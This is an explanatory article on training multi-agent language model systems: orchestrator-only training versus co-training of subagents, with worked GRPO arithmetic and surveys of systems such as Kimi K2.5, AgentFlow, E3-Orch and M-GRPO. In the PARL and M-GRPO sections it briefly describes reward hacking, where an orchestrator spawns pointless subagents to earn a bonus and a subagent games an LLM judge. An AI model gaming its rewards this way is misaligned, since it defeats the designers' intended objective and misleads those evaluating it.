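# Training the orchestrator alone or co-training every role in multi-agent language model systems

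## What is an orchestrator with subagents, and which parts can training change?

Some AI systems divide a task among several running copies of a language model. One copy, the orchestrator, splits the task into parts, assigns them to the other copies and writes the final answer. The other copies, called subagents, each work on one part separately and return a result. Developers use this arrangement mostly for work that is too long for one copy to fit in its context window or too slow to do step by step, such as research across many web pages. Researchers also call the orchestrator the main agent, lead agent, planner or supervisor.

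Each running copy of a model is called an instance and has its own context, the text it can read at that moment. Several instances can run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models perform as orchestrators, further defines such a system as one in which the orchestrator creates subagents as needed instead of drawing on a fixed team, and the subagents can work at the same time.

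Developers can improve these systems with reinforcement learning. The system attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Orchestrator-only training changes the orchestrator and keeps the subagents on a fixed copy of the weights. Co-training changes every role, based on the result they reached together. Much of the difference between the two methods is one switch in one formula, which is easier to follow with a concrete task.

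### One task, from request to answer

Suppose a user asks for a table of the 40 largest shipping companies, listing each one's founding year, head office, chief executive, revenue and number of employees. That makes 200 cells to look up. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model both to lead a search team and to do the searching on tasks like this one. Its training tables were typically a little smaller, with a median of 30 rows and 6 columns.

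The orchestrator needs a list of the 40 companies that belong in the table before it can start on the cells. It first delegates finding them, perhaps to two subagents that consult different rankings. Once the list comes back, it delegates the details. In the system of Xu and colleagues, the orchestrator may start at most ten subagents per turn. It could give each subagent one company and go through four rounds, or give each subagent four companies and finish in one. The orchestrator makes this choice through the text it writes, not by following a rule in the software, so training can change it.

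A subagent starts with only general instructions for its role and the prompt that the orchestrator wrote for it. It does not see the user's request or the other subagents' work. In this system, it searches and reads web pages for up to 20 turns, then writes up what it found. The orchestrator waits until every subagent in the round has finished. The software then copies each subagent's last message into the orchestrator's context, without the reasoning that preceded it or the web pages. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it can make errors in a subagent's summary hard for the orchestrator to spot.

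Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, call this a call-and-return protocol, in which the orchestrator sends a subtask specification, with some context if needed, and the subagent returns evidence and summaries. For the orchestrator, this is much like using a search engine. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats delegation as a literal tool call with four fields: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and the model that will do the work. Systems differ in what else the orchestrator may do. Xu and colleagues give it only delegation as a tool, to keep raw search results out of its context. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, let it search for itself when a question is too small to be worth delegating.

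If two reports give different revenue figures for a company, the orchestrator can send another subagent to check. The orchestrator eventually writes the table. During training, a program compares the table with a reference answer and produces a score, called the outcome reward. The whole attempt, including everything the orchestrator and its subagents wrote, is called a rollout.

A rollout is therefore a set of separate texts, one per instance, and the subagents produce most of the text. In Xu and colleagues' trained system, rollouts averaged 91 turns, 3.8 of them by the orchestrator.

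### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing the next step is called a policy. A policy-gradient method uses the policy to produce a whole rollout, then uses the rollout's score to adjust the weights slightly, making the tokens in a good rollout more probable and those in a bad one less probable. Nobody has to label which tokens made the difference. A single rollout is very noisy evidence of which choices helped, but over many rollouts, choices that appear more often in good ones than in bad ones become more probable.

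"Good" needs a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network, as Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, explains in a survey of the field, where GRPO is the usual choice. The algorithm samples K rollouts of the same task and measures each against the group. If rollout k earned the reward $R_k$, its advantage is

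$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the K rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Take K = 4, and let the reward be the share of cells in the shipping table that are correct:

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.6. The squared differences add up to 0.20, so the variance is a quarter of that, 0.05, and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Rollout 3 has half its cells right but receives a negative advantage because the average attempt did better.

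Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 would produce the same four advantages. If all four rollouts score alike, every difference is zero and the group leaves the weights where they were. (Wu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, so that this case does not end in a division by zero.)

### The mask

The update that rollout k contributes is, up to a step size,

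$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_k \sum_{t} m_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $w_t$ for a token in the rollout, and $c_t$ for everything that preceded it in the same instance's context. $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one in the opposite direction. The sum runs over every token in every text of the rollout, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that do not. Real training code adds refinements that do not change the role of the mask. For instance, Xu and colleagues average over tokens and over agents, so that a rollout with many subagents does not dominate the others, and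 they clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities.

Every design gives tool-returned text a mask of 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the model did not write the search results, so reinforcing them only trains it to predict a search engine's output. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that leaving such tokens in the loss destabilises training, with large gradient spikes whenever a tool returns something unexpected.

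The two designs differ in how they mask the subagents' tokens. Orchestrator-only training sets m to 0 on them, as for search results, while co-training sets m to 1. A subagent's report appears twice in a rollout, and co-training counts it only where the subagent writes it. The copy in the orchestrator's context is input, so m is 0 there under both designs.

Based on the turn counts above, orchestrator-only training on rollouts like those of Xu and colleagues would use roughly 4% of the turns but still require generating all of them.

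### What passes between the instances

Neither orchestrator-only training nor co-training sends an error signal from the final table back through the orchestrator and into the subagents. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works only through operations that have a derivative, and the subagents' reports reach the orchestrator as sampled text. Sampling is a discrete choice, such as between the tokens "1904" and "1905", so it has no derivative. The policy-gradient formula doesn't need to measure how a small change in the report would change the reward. It treats the report as fixed and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the orchestrator wrote, from the subtask prompt before the report to the table after it. If the subagents' tokens are included in training, they get their own terms in the formula's sum, and the final table affects those terms only through a number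 called the advantage.

Some wording in the literature could mislead readers into thinking that gradients pass between agents. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes an orchestrator trained with frozen subagents, treats subagent outputs as "environmental observations rather than differentiable decision points". A reader could infer that unfreezing the subagents would make their outputs differentiable, but it would not. Hong and colleagues write that placing agents on separate servers disrupts "end-to-end gradient flow", but moving both models onto one machine would not create a gradient between them. In their method, each server updates its own model on that model's own tokens, and the servers exchange rewards through a shared database. The gradient-flow arrows in Zhang's diagrams of training regimes make sense as marking which components an update reaches.

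(A derivative could in principle pass between instances that exchanged vectors of numbers in place of words. Zhang mentions one system of that type, LatentMAS, whose reported gains came without any training.)

In both designs, the orchestrator learns about its subagents through the reward. If vague subtask prompts lead to thin reports, and thin reports lead to half-empty tables, rollouts with vague prompts get negative advantages, and those prompts become less probable. This still happens when the subagents are frozen, because freezing only removes their terms from the training objective.

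### Two choices that look like one

"Freezing" the subagents usually covers two decisions. The first is whether the weights the subagents run on stay fixed at a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) or are live, meaning they change as training goes on. The second is whether to mask the subagents' tokens, which excludes them from the loss, the quantity from which training computes its gradients. Each decision can be made independently of the other, so there are four possible designs.

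| | Subagent tokens outside the loss (m = 0) | Subagent tokens in the loss (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subagent weights | Orchestrator-only training | Off-policy learning from a frozen copy |
| Live subagent weights | Orchestrator-role training on a shared live network | Co-training |

The logarithm of a rollout's probability shows why the cells differ. *FlowSteer* (2026) splits it, for a single agent, into a sum over the policy's tokens and a sum over the environment's tokens. With subagents there is a further term:

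$$\log p(\text{rollout}) = \sum_{\text{orchestrator}} \log \pi_\theta \; + \sum_{\text{subagents}} \log \pi_{\text{sub}} \; + \sum_{\text{tools}} \log p_{\text{env}}$$

The tool term does not contain $\theta$, so its gradient is zero, and *FlowSteer* concludes that masking it out introduces no bias. The same holds for the subagent term as long as $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ runs on a fixed checkpoint. Orchestrator-only training therefore computes the correct gradient for getting the most out of these particular subagents. *Kimi K2.5* and *E³-Orch* (2026) belong in this cell because both update only the orchestrator and treat the frozen subagents as part of the environment.

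When the subagents run on the live weights, $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ depends on $\theta$, so co-training keeps the term. Xu et al. and Wu et al. train one shared network that plays both roles under different prompts. Hong et al. train a separate network for each role, so the formula applies to each network with its own tokens. Zhang's survey sorts training methods into three regimes: frozen subagents, joint training with a shared baseline, and decoupled training with a separate advantage signal for each role. The last two both fall in the co-training cell and use the same mask, but they compute advantages from rewards differently.

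The lower left cell combines live weights with a mask of 0. It arises only with a shared network, because a separate subagent network whose tokens were always masked would never be updated. Here the mask discards a nonzero term. Every update to the orchestrator's tokens also changes the subagents slightly, since they share the weights, but the update ignores whether that change makes them better or worse at their subtasks. Masking a model's own tokens is a legitimate choice in other settings. For example, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) counts a model's reasoning but deliberately masks its final answer. For orchestrators, the closest work is *Recursive Language Models* (2025), which studies models that call language models on pieces of a long input. It trained a model on only the top-level turns, on the hypothesis that the calls below are ordinary requests and the hard part is learning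 to operate at the top level. That training imitated a larger model's recorded attempts and used no reward, so it doesn't test this cell.

The upper right cell is nearly empty. If the subagents' weights are fixed, the gradient of their own term is zero whether or not their tokens are masked. Those tokens can affect training only if the trainer computes their probability under the live network, then makes that network more or less likely to produce text that a different policy wrote. This is called off-policy learning. GRPO's rollouts always come from slightly outdated weights, so it uses the ratio of new to old probabilities to handle a small mismatch. Over a whole training run, though, the live network drifts much further than that from a fixed checkpoint.

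Saying that a system "trains only the main agent" therefore establishes that the subagents' text is excluded from the training objective, but not whether the subagents run on the weights being updated. *Kimi K2.5* specifies that its subagents' text is excluded and that they run on fixed intermediate checkpoints.

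## How does training work when only the orchestrator is updated?

When only the orchestrator is trained, the system has one learner among many instances. This simplifies training but limits what the system can get better at.

### Frozen subagents as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task through states, actions and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action. An orchestrator's state $s_t$ is the text in its context. When it delegates, its action $a_t$ is the instruction it writes. The next state is the same context with the instruction and the subagent's report $o_t$ added:

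$$o_t \sim p_{\text{sub}}(\,\cdot \mid a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The symbol ∼ means that the report is a random sample, so two identical instructions can bring back different reports. But the distribution $p_{\text{sub}}$ behind them stays the same throughout training, provided that the weights, the tools and the sampling settings do. (Live web pages change as well, but they do so under any training method.)

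Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, write this out for a system called AgentFlow, which has four modules. A planner chooses the next sub-goal and a tool, an executor runs the tool, a verifier decides whether the results so far are enough, and a generator writes the answer. All four start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training changes only the planner. Leaving out the list of tools, which never changes, the probability of a rollout with T turns is

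$$p_\theta = \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, M_t)\; \mathcal{E}(e_t \mid a_t)\; \mathcal{V}(v_t \mid q, e_t, M_t)\Big]\; \mathcal{G}(o \mid q, M_T)$$

where $q$ is the question, $M_t$ the record of earlier turns, $e_t$ the tool's result, $v_t$ the verifier's yes or no, and $o$ the answer. Only the planner's factor $\pi_\theta$ contains the trainable weights, so the executor $\mathcal{E}$, the verifier $\mathcal{V}$ and the generator $\mathcal{G}$ belong to the environment.

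Updating only the orchestrator makes training an ordinary single-agent problem, so existing single-agent methods apply. Because the subagents don't change, what the orchestrator learns about them stays true. If instructions that name the financial year bring back better revenue figures early in training, they will still do so at the end. The subagents can also be models whose weights the trainer can't access, since training needs no gradients from them. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller over a pool of models that included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet.

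When only the orchestrator is trained, the subagents don't get better at their own work. Zhang notes that the gains of the Puppeteer controller are bounded by the existing pool of subagents. The orchestrator can still improve results by changing what it asks for and how often. Suppose a subagent finds the right revenue figure 50% of the time after a vague instruction and 70% of the time after the best possible one. Training can teach the orchestrator to write the better instruction, but it can't raise a single subagent's accuracy above 70%. It can also teach the orchestrator to send three subagents and go with the majority, which would be right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$ if their errors were independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

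### Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI applied this design to a model with about a trillion parameters. It calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) and the resulting system Agent Swarm. *Kimi K2.5* describes an orchestrator that can search, browse and run code itself, and that has two tools for delegating. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt (its standing instructions), and the other sends that subagent a task. The orchestrator writes both the system prompt and the task.

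Moonshot says it freezes the subagents because co-training them would make credit assignment ambiguous and training unstable. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. In the shipping example, a table with 90% of its cells right earns a positive advantage, and co-training on that score alone would also reinforce the subagent that looked up the wrong chief executive. Freezing removes this problem because no subagent receives an update. Moonshot also expects training to converge more robustly when coordination is separated from execution. These are design arguments, and Moonshot presents no co-trained run to test them against.

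PARL's stability depends on its underlying algorithm as well as on freezing. The algorithm drops the gradient of any token whose probability has moved too far since the model sampled it, which Moonshot calls essential for stability on long tool-use tasks. To compute advantages, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

To save computation, Moonshot first trains the orchestrator with small subagents and then switches to larger ones. The transition rule is therefore fixed within each phase and changes at the switch. The orchestrator then has to learn whether the larger subagents can handle bigger subtasks or shorter instructions. Moonshot's account of PARL describes no other stages, including any later phase that trains the subagents. The account dates from February 2026 and covers K2.5, so Moonshot may train its later models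 differently.

### Rewards for delegating

An orchestrator that can do the work itself may never learn to delegate. PARL therefore adds two temporary terms to the reward:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training.

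The first added term counters what *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse, a local optimum in which the orchestrator falls back on working alone. For example, suppose the orchestrator initially solves 50% of tasks by itself but only 40% when it delegates, because its instructions are still poor. With the outcome reward alone, training makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator stops practising it before its instructions improve. If $\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}$ adds 0.2 to each rollout that delegates, the average reward is 0.6 for delegating and 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating. Once delegation succeeds more often than working alone, the bonus is no longer necessary.

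An orchestrator could collect the bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The $r_{\text{finish}}$ term makes empty or impossible subtasks less rewarding. It probably can't rule out trivial subtasks, since those also finish. This is one reason it matters that both weights end at zero, leaving only the outcome to be rewarded.

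### Critical steps

Once the bonuses have gone, a limit on time still favours delegation. PARL budgets each rollout in critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run side by side. It divides a rollout into T stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and if it starts a group of subagents, it waits for the slowest:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

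$S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent i takes. For the shipping table, a rollout might look like this:

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the companies | 1 | 6, 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 2. Look up the details | 1 | 12, 15, 11, 20 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

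The rollout takes 31 critical steps, although the instances take 75 steps in total. If the orchestrator split the second stage more evenly, into 15, 15, 14 and 14, the total would stay the same but the critical steps would fall to 26. A fifth subagent that repeated another subagent's 12-step search would raise the total to 87 and leave the critical steps at 31. Counting critical steps therefore rewards balanced splits but does not penalise duplicated work, as long as the duplicate finishes before the slowest subagent.

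The training tasks also encourage parallel work. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that require many independent searches or several lines of reasoning, and added tasks such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish these within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, yet both accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose gradually during training.

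### What the swarm scored

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, a set of web research questions with answers that are hard to find, on WideSearch, where the task is to collect many facts from many sources, and on a benchmark of its own:

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
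| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

The WideSearch figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. Moonshot also reports that the swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

On BrowseComp, the swarm beats the plain single agent by 17.8 points. A crude form of context management, deleting the agent's whole history whenever it grows past a limit, adds 14.3 points without any subagents, so the swarm's lead over a single agent that uses it is only 3.5 points. That difference deserves some caution because the BrowseComp scores come from single runs, whereas the WideSearch scores average four. The gain on the in-house benchmark is 16.7 points, but Moonshot designed its tasks to reward splitting the work.

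All of these figures compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show whether training only the orchestrator beats co-training. They also don't isolate the benefit of training the orchestrator, because *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give scores for the same swarm with an untrained orchestrator.

### How much training adds when the subagents stay the same

AgentFlow provides the missing comparison on a much smaller scale. Li and colleagues kept the executor, verifier and generator fixed and changed only the planner. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter planner, the system averaged 38.5% on six benchmarks of search, mathematics and general assistance. Replacing that planner with GPT-4o, a far larger model, raised the average by 5.8 points. Training the small planner with reinforcement learning instead raised it by 17.2 points, to 55.7%.

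In AgentFlow's training, the grader gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every turn in a rollout received the same advantage. Training substantially changed which tools the planner used. On medical exam questions, Google Search fell from 66.2% of tool calls to 10.9%, while Wikipedia search rose from none to 59.8%. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's modest gain to its being static and therefore unable to co-adapt with the rest of the system. But in AgentFlow only the planner adapts, learning to work with three other modules that stay fixed.

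Training by imitation did much worse. When Li and colleagues trained the small planner to copy GPT-4o's recorded planning, the average score fell by 19.0 points. They argue that matching a larger model's tokens does not teach a planner to recover from its own mistakes or respond to what its tools return.

A system with a trained planner can also score much higher than its frozen parts do alone. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone scored 6.7%, AgentFlow with an untrained planner scored 16.7%, and AgentFlow with a trained planner scored 40.0%. Some of the gain may come from the planner doing mathematics in its own text, since training updates its weights but not the executor's.

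Puppeteer's orchestrator has a narrower role, as it only picks which agent acts next and writes no instructions. Each agent combines a language model with a reasoning style, such as criticising or summarising, and possibly some tools. Training updates only the orchestrator, which starts from a variant of Llama 3.1. The reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for computation that grows with each step. Dang and colleagues give an update rule based on REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies the gradient of each rollout by its total reward. Zhang describes Puppeteer as having a learned critic that scores each delegation, but this update rule does not include one.

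With a pool of large models, training raised Puppeteer's average over four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773. With a varied pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and two of the four scores fell. When every agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.615. Dang and colleagues say the small-model results show a similar trend, which fits the single-model pool better than the varied one. Token use fell during training in almost all settings. The controller learned to stop earlier with large models, while with small ones it mostly learned to pick agents that used fewer tokens.

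### Credit among the orchestrator's own decisions

When the other roles are frozen, only the orchestrator gets credit for a rollout, but it makes many decisions in each one, and it's impossible to tell from a single score which of them helped. AgentFlow relies on many rollouts to average out the noise. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares individual decisions more directly. Its orchestrator, also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly sets an intermediate goal (a milestone) and writes a plan that assigns subtasks to frozen executors. Training starts from two complete rollouts per question. The software then returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans, keeps everything before them, samples a different decision and runs the rest again. This produces up to 16 further rollouts, and those that branch from the same point differ only from that decision onward.

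A frozen executor is still random, so a good plan can fail by bad luck. The performance reward takes this into account. If a decision led to n rollouts, of which k succeeded, the reward is

$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)}$$

where B is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate exceeds that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, and four in four give 0.996, whereas a plain average would be 1 in both cases. With no successes, the reward is 0.5 however many attempts there were. Two smaller rewards, each with a tenth of the weight, favour cheap execution and well-formed plans.

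When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching rollouts with independent ones, average scores fell from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics, from 66.5 to 62.3 on household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2 to 10.0 on research questions. Replacing the performance reward with a plain average lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Credit assignment is evidently still a practical problem even when only one policy is learning.

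The E³-Orch team reran AgentFlow and Puppeteer with the same orchestrator model, executors and tools as its own system. On AIME 2024, E³-Orch scored 35.0%, AgentFlow 32.8% and Puppeteer 30.5%. This comparison is fairer than one based on the results in the original papers, although the team that ran it also built the top-scoring system.

### Subagents the orchestrator had not met in training

An orchestrator trained with one set of frozen subagents might depend on their quirks and fail with others. K2.5's orchestrator may already have been tested with different subagents from those it trained with, since training used intermediate checkpoints and Moonshot describes the test subagents as based on K2.5. But *Kimi K2.5* doesn't compare results with the two sets of subagents.

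Liu and colleagues tested transfer directly. During training, their orchestrator had two executors to choose from, under the anonymous names model_a and model_b. It read a text profile that ranked them by capability and cost. In the example configuration that the authors print, both names stand for the same Qwen model, with model_b having twice the context window. At evaluation they changed the pool in three ways without retraining: they added a larger Qwen model as a third option, swapped one executor for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, or replaced the executors with GPT-5-mini. They also tested AgentFlow and MasRouter, a system that uses a chain of controllers to assign roles and models. The table gives scores on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require browsing, tools and files:

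| Executors at evaluation | E³-Orch | AgentFlow | MasRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen 7B profiles, as in training | 20.5 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| A 14B model added | 23.1 | 17.4 | 8.5 |
| One replaced by a mathematics model | 21.4 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.7 | 42.4 | 31.2 |

E³-Orch improved with every new pool, on all seven benchmarks and on GAIA. With the 14B model available, it also used fewer executor tokens than either rival, so it did not simply send everything to the strongest model. MasRouter lost about half its GAIA score when the Qwen pool changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the text profiles, because a new executor changes the text given to their orchestrator, whereas it gives MasRouter's controllers more options to choose from.

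Most of the gain with GPT-5-mini comes from the better executor, since a single GPT-5-mini agent with tools already scored 29.1. The lead over MAS-Zero, which designs a team for each question without any training, is a fairer measure of transfer. On GAIA, E³-Orch led MAS-Zero by 9.0 points with the executors used in training and by 12.2 with GPT-5-mini. The lead persisted when the executor changed, but training can't explain all of it because the two systems also organise the work differently. Liu and colleagues did not retrain the orchestrator with GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear how much better it would have done after training with those subagents.

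## How does training work when every role is updated on the joint outcome?

Co-training lets the subagents get better at their own work, so the 70% limit on the frozen subagent in the earlier example no longer holds. But the designers then have to decide what reward to give a subagent for a result it only partly caused, and how much its text should weigh in the update. They have not settled on one answer. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey pool, 10 use one reward shared by the whole team and 15 combine several kinds of reward.

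### Separate weights: M-GRPO

Hong and colleagues, most of them at Ant Group, published Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (M-GRPO) in November 2025. It trains two separate copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one as the orchestrator and the other as the subagent. The orchestrator plans, delegates and can call a tool for logic and mathematics, while the subagent searches and reads web pages. The two roles therefore work with quite different text, and Hong and colleagues argue that a single set of weights would hold back specialisation.

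Each role has its own reward:

$$R_{\text{orch}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{correct}}$$

$$R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}$$

The format term checks the structure of the role's own output. The term $r_{\text{correct}}$ measures the correctness of the orchestrator's final answer and has the same value in both formulas. The term $r_{\text{judge}}$ is a local reward, another language model's rating of how well the subagent carried out its subtask. An output with an invalid structure earns a total reward of 0 because it could break the software that reads it. A system that hasn't yet learned the formats would earn mostly zeros, so training begins with simple questions until the system follows the formats reliably, then moves to harder ones that the untrained system seldom got right.

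Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. Too much weight on the final answer makes the subagent's updates noisy, because a subagent can do its part well and still lose reward when the orchestrator fails elsewhere. If the judge has too much weight, the subagent can learn to earn reward from the judge in ways that don't help the final answer.

Take the question "Which of the five largest shipping companies is the oldest, and who runs it?" The orchestrator delegates three times: for a list of the five companies, for their founding years, and for the chief executive of the oldest one. Suppose that the judge rates from 0 to 1, that every output is well formed and that the final answer is right. The orchestrator then earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the three subagents earn different amounts. The table also gives their rewards in another rollout, where the same three reports came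 back but the orchestrator named the wrong company:

| Subtask | Judge's rating | Reward (advantage), right answer | Reward (advantage), wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the companies | 0.9 | 0.95 (+1.50) | 0.55 (−0.50) |
| Find the founding years | 0.2 | 0.60 (−0.25) | 0.20 (−2.25) |
| Find the chief executive | 0.8 | 0.90 (+1.25) | 0.50 (−0.75) |

The advantages are based on an assumed average subagent reward of 0.65 for this question, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In the successful rollout, the poor report on founding years gets a negative advantage even though the final answer was right. A reward based only on the final answer could not single it out. In the failed rollout, the careful list of companies gets a negative advantage because of the orchestrator's mistake. Hong and colleagues want to limit this noise, and a weight of 0.4 reduces it but does not remove it.

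### Unequal numbers of calls

GRPO compares rollouts in a group of fixed size, but an orchestrator may delegate three times in one rollout and seven times in the next. Hong and colleagues sample K = 8 rollouts per question and fix a target of d = 8 subagent texts per rollout. They recommend using a preliminary test to choose d so that about 99% of rollouts make at most d calls. The software brings each rollout to eight subagent texts by randomly duplicating some of its texts if it has fewer and randomly dropping some if it has more.

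The rollout above has three subagent texts, so the software adds five copies. Suppose it draws the list of companies twice, the founding years once and the chief executive twice. The batch then contains these texts three, two and three times, respectively, and every copy has the same reward and advantage as its original. A different draw could give the founding years more weight and the list less. On average, each text appears 8/3 ≈ 2.7 times.

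After this step, the question has 8 × 8 = 64 subagent texts, and the advantage of text i in rollout k is

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_{\text{sub}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{sub}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{sub}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 64 rewards. The orchestrator's advantage comes from its own eight rewards. Every rollout supplies exactly eight subagent texts, so each one accounts for an eighth of the subagent's update, regardless of how often its orchestrator delegated. (If the orchestrator answers without delegating at all, there is nothing to duplicate, and the published rule does not cover that case.)

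The group of 64 mixes subtasks. Finding a chief executive is easier than checking five founding years, so texts on easy subtasks will tend to score above the mean and texts on hard ones below it. Mixing subtasks shouldn't bias the update much, since subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average direction of a policy gradient unchanged. But it makes individual updates noisier than comparing each text's reward only with those of other attempts at the same subtask.

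### Two servers and a shared database

The two networks run on separate clusters of 32 GPUs each. During a rollout, a controller passes subtasks from the orchestrator to the subagent and returns the reports. When the rollout ends, the orchestrator's server scores the final answer, updates the orchestrator and writes the score to a shared database. The subagent's server reads the score, which it needs to compute the 0.4 term, adds the format check and the judge's rating, computes the 64 advantages and updates the subagent.

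The servers exchange nothing else for the update, but they still have to stay synchronized, because a subagent text is most useful for training if the current version of the subagent wrote it. Hong and colleagues found that fixing the number of texts per rollout worked better than an earlier version that trained on staler data without aligning the two sides.

### One shared network: WideSeek-R1

WideSeek-R1 (Xu and colleagues, February 2026) uses a simpler method. One network plays both roles, and every instance in a rollout receives the same reward. Most of the reward is the F1 score of the table's cells. A table in valid format adds 0.1, and using a browsing tool at least once adds 0.05. Overlong responses reduce the reward by up to 0.1, and an invalid format sets the whole reward to 0.

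The software normalises the reward within the group of rollouts, as in ordinary GRPO, and gives the resulting advantage $A_k$ to every token of every instance in rollout k. Xu and colleagues chose not to divide the credit because they expected a complicated scheme to invite reward hacking. The training objective, which the updates try to raise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{a=1}^{N_k} \frac{1}{L_{k,a}}\sum_{j=1}^{L_{k,a}} \min\big(\rho_j A_k,\; \text{clip}(\rho_j,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A_k\big)\right]$$

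Here $N_k$ is the number of instances in rollout k, including the orchestrator, and $L_{k,a}$ is the number of tokens that instance a wrote over all its turns. The ratio $\rho_j$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes a token's gradient if its advantage is positive and its probability has risen by more than 28%, or if its advantage is negative and its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

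The innermost average runs over all the tokens of one instance. If a subagent writes 100 tokens in one turn and 900 in the next, the longer turn gets 90% of that subagent's weight. If the formula averaged within each turn first, each turn would get half the weight, and a token in the short turn would count nine times as much as one in the long turn.

The average over instances keeps large teams from dominating. Imagine two rollouts of the same task in which every instance writes 1,000 tokens:

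| | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | 2 | 20 |
| Instances, with the orchestrator | 3 | 21 |
| Tokens | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Share of the update if instances are summed | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Share of the update if instances are averaged | 50% | 50% |

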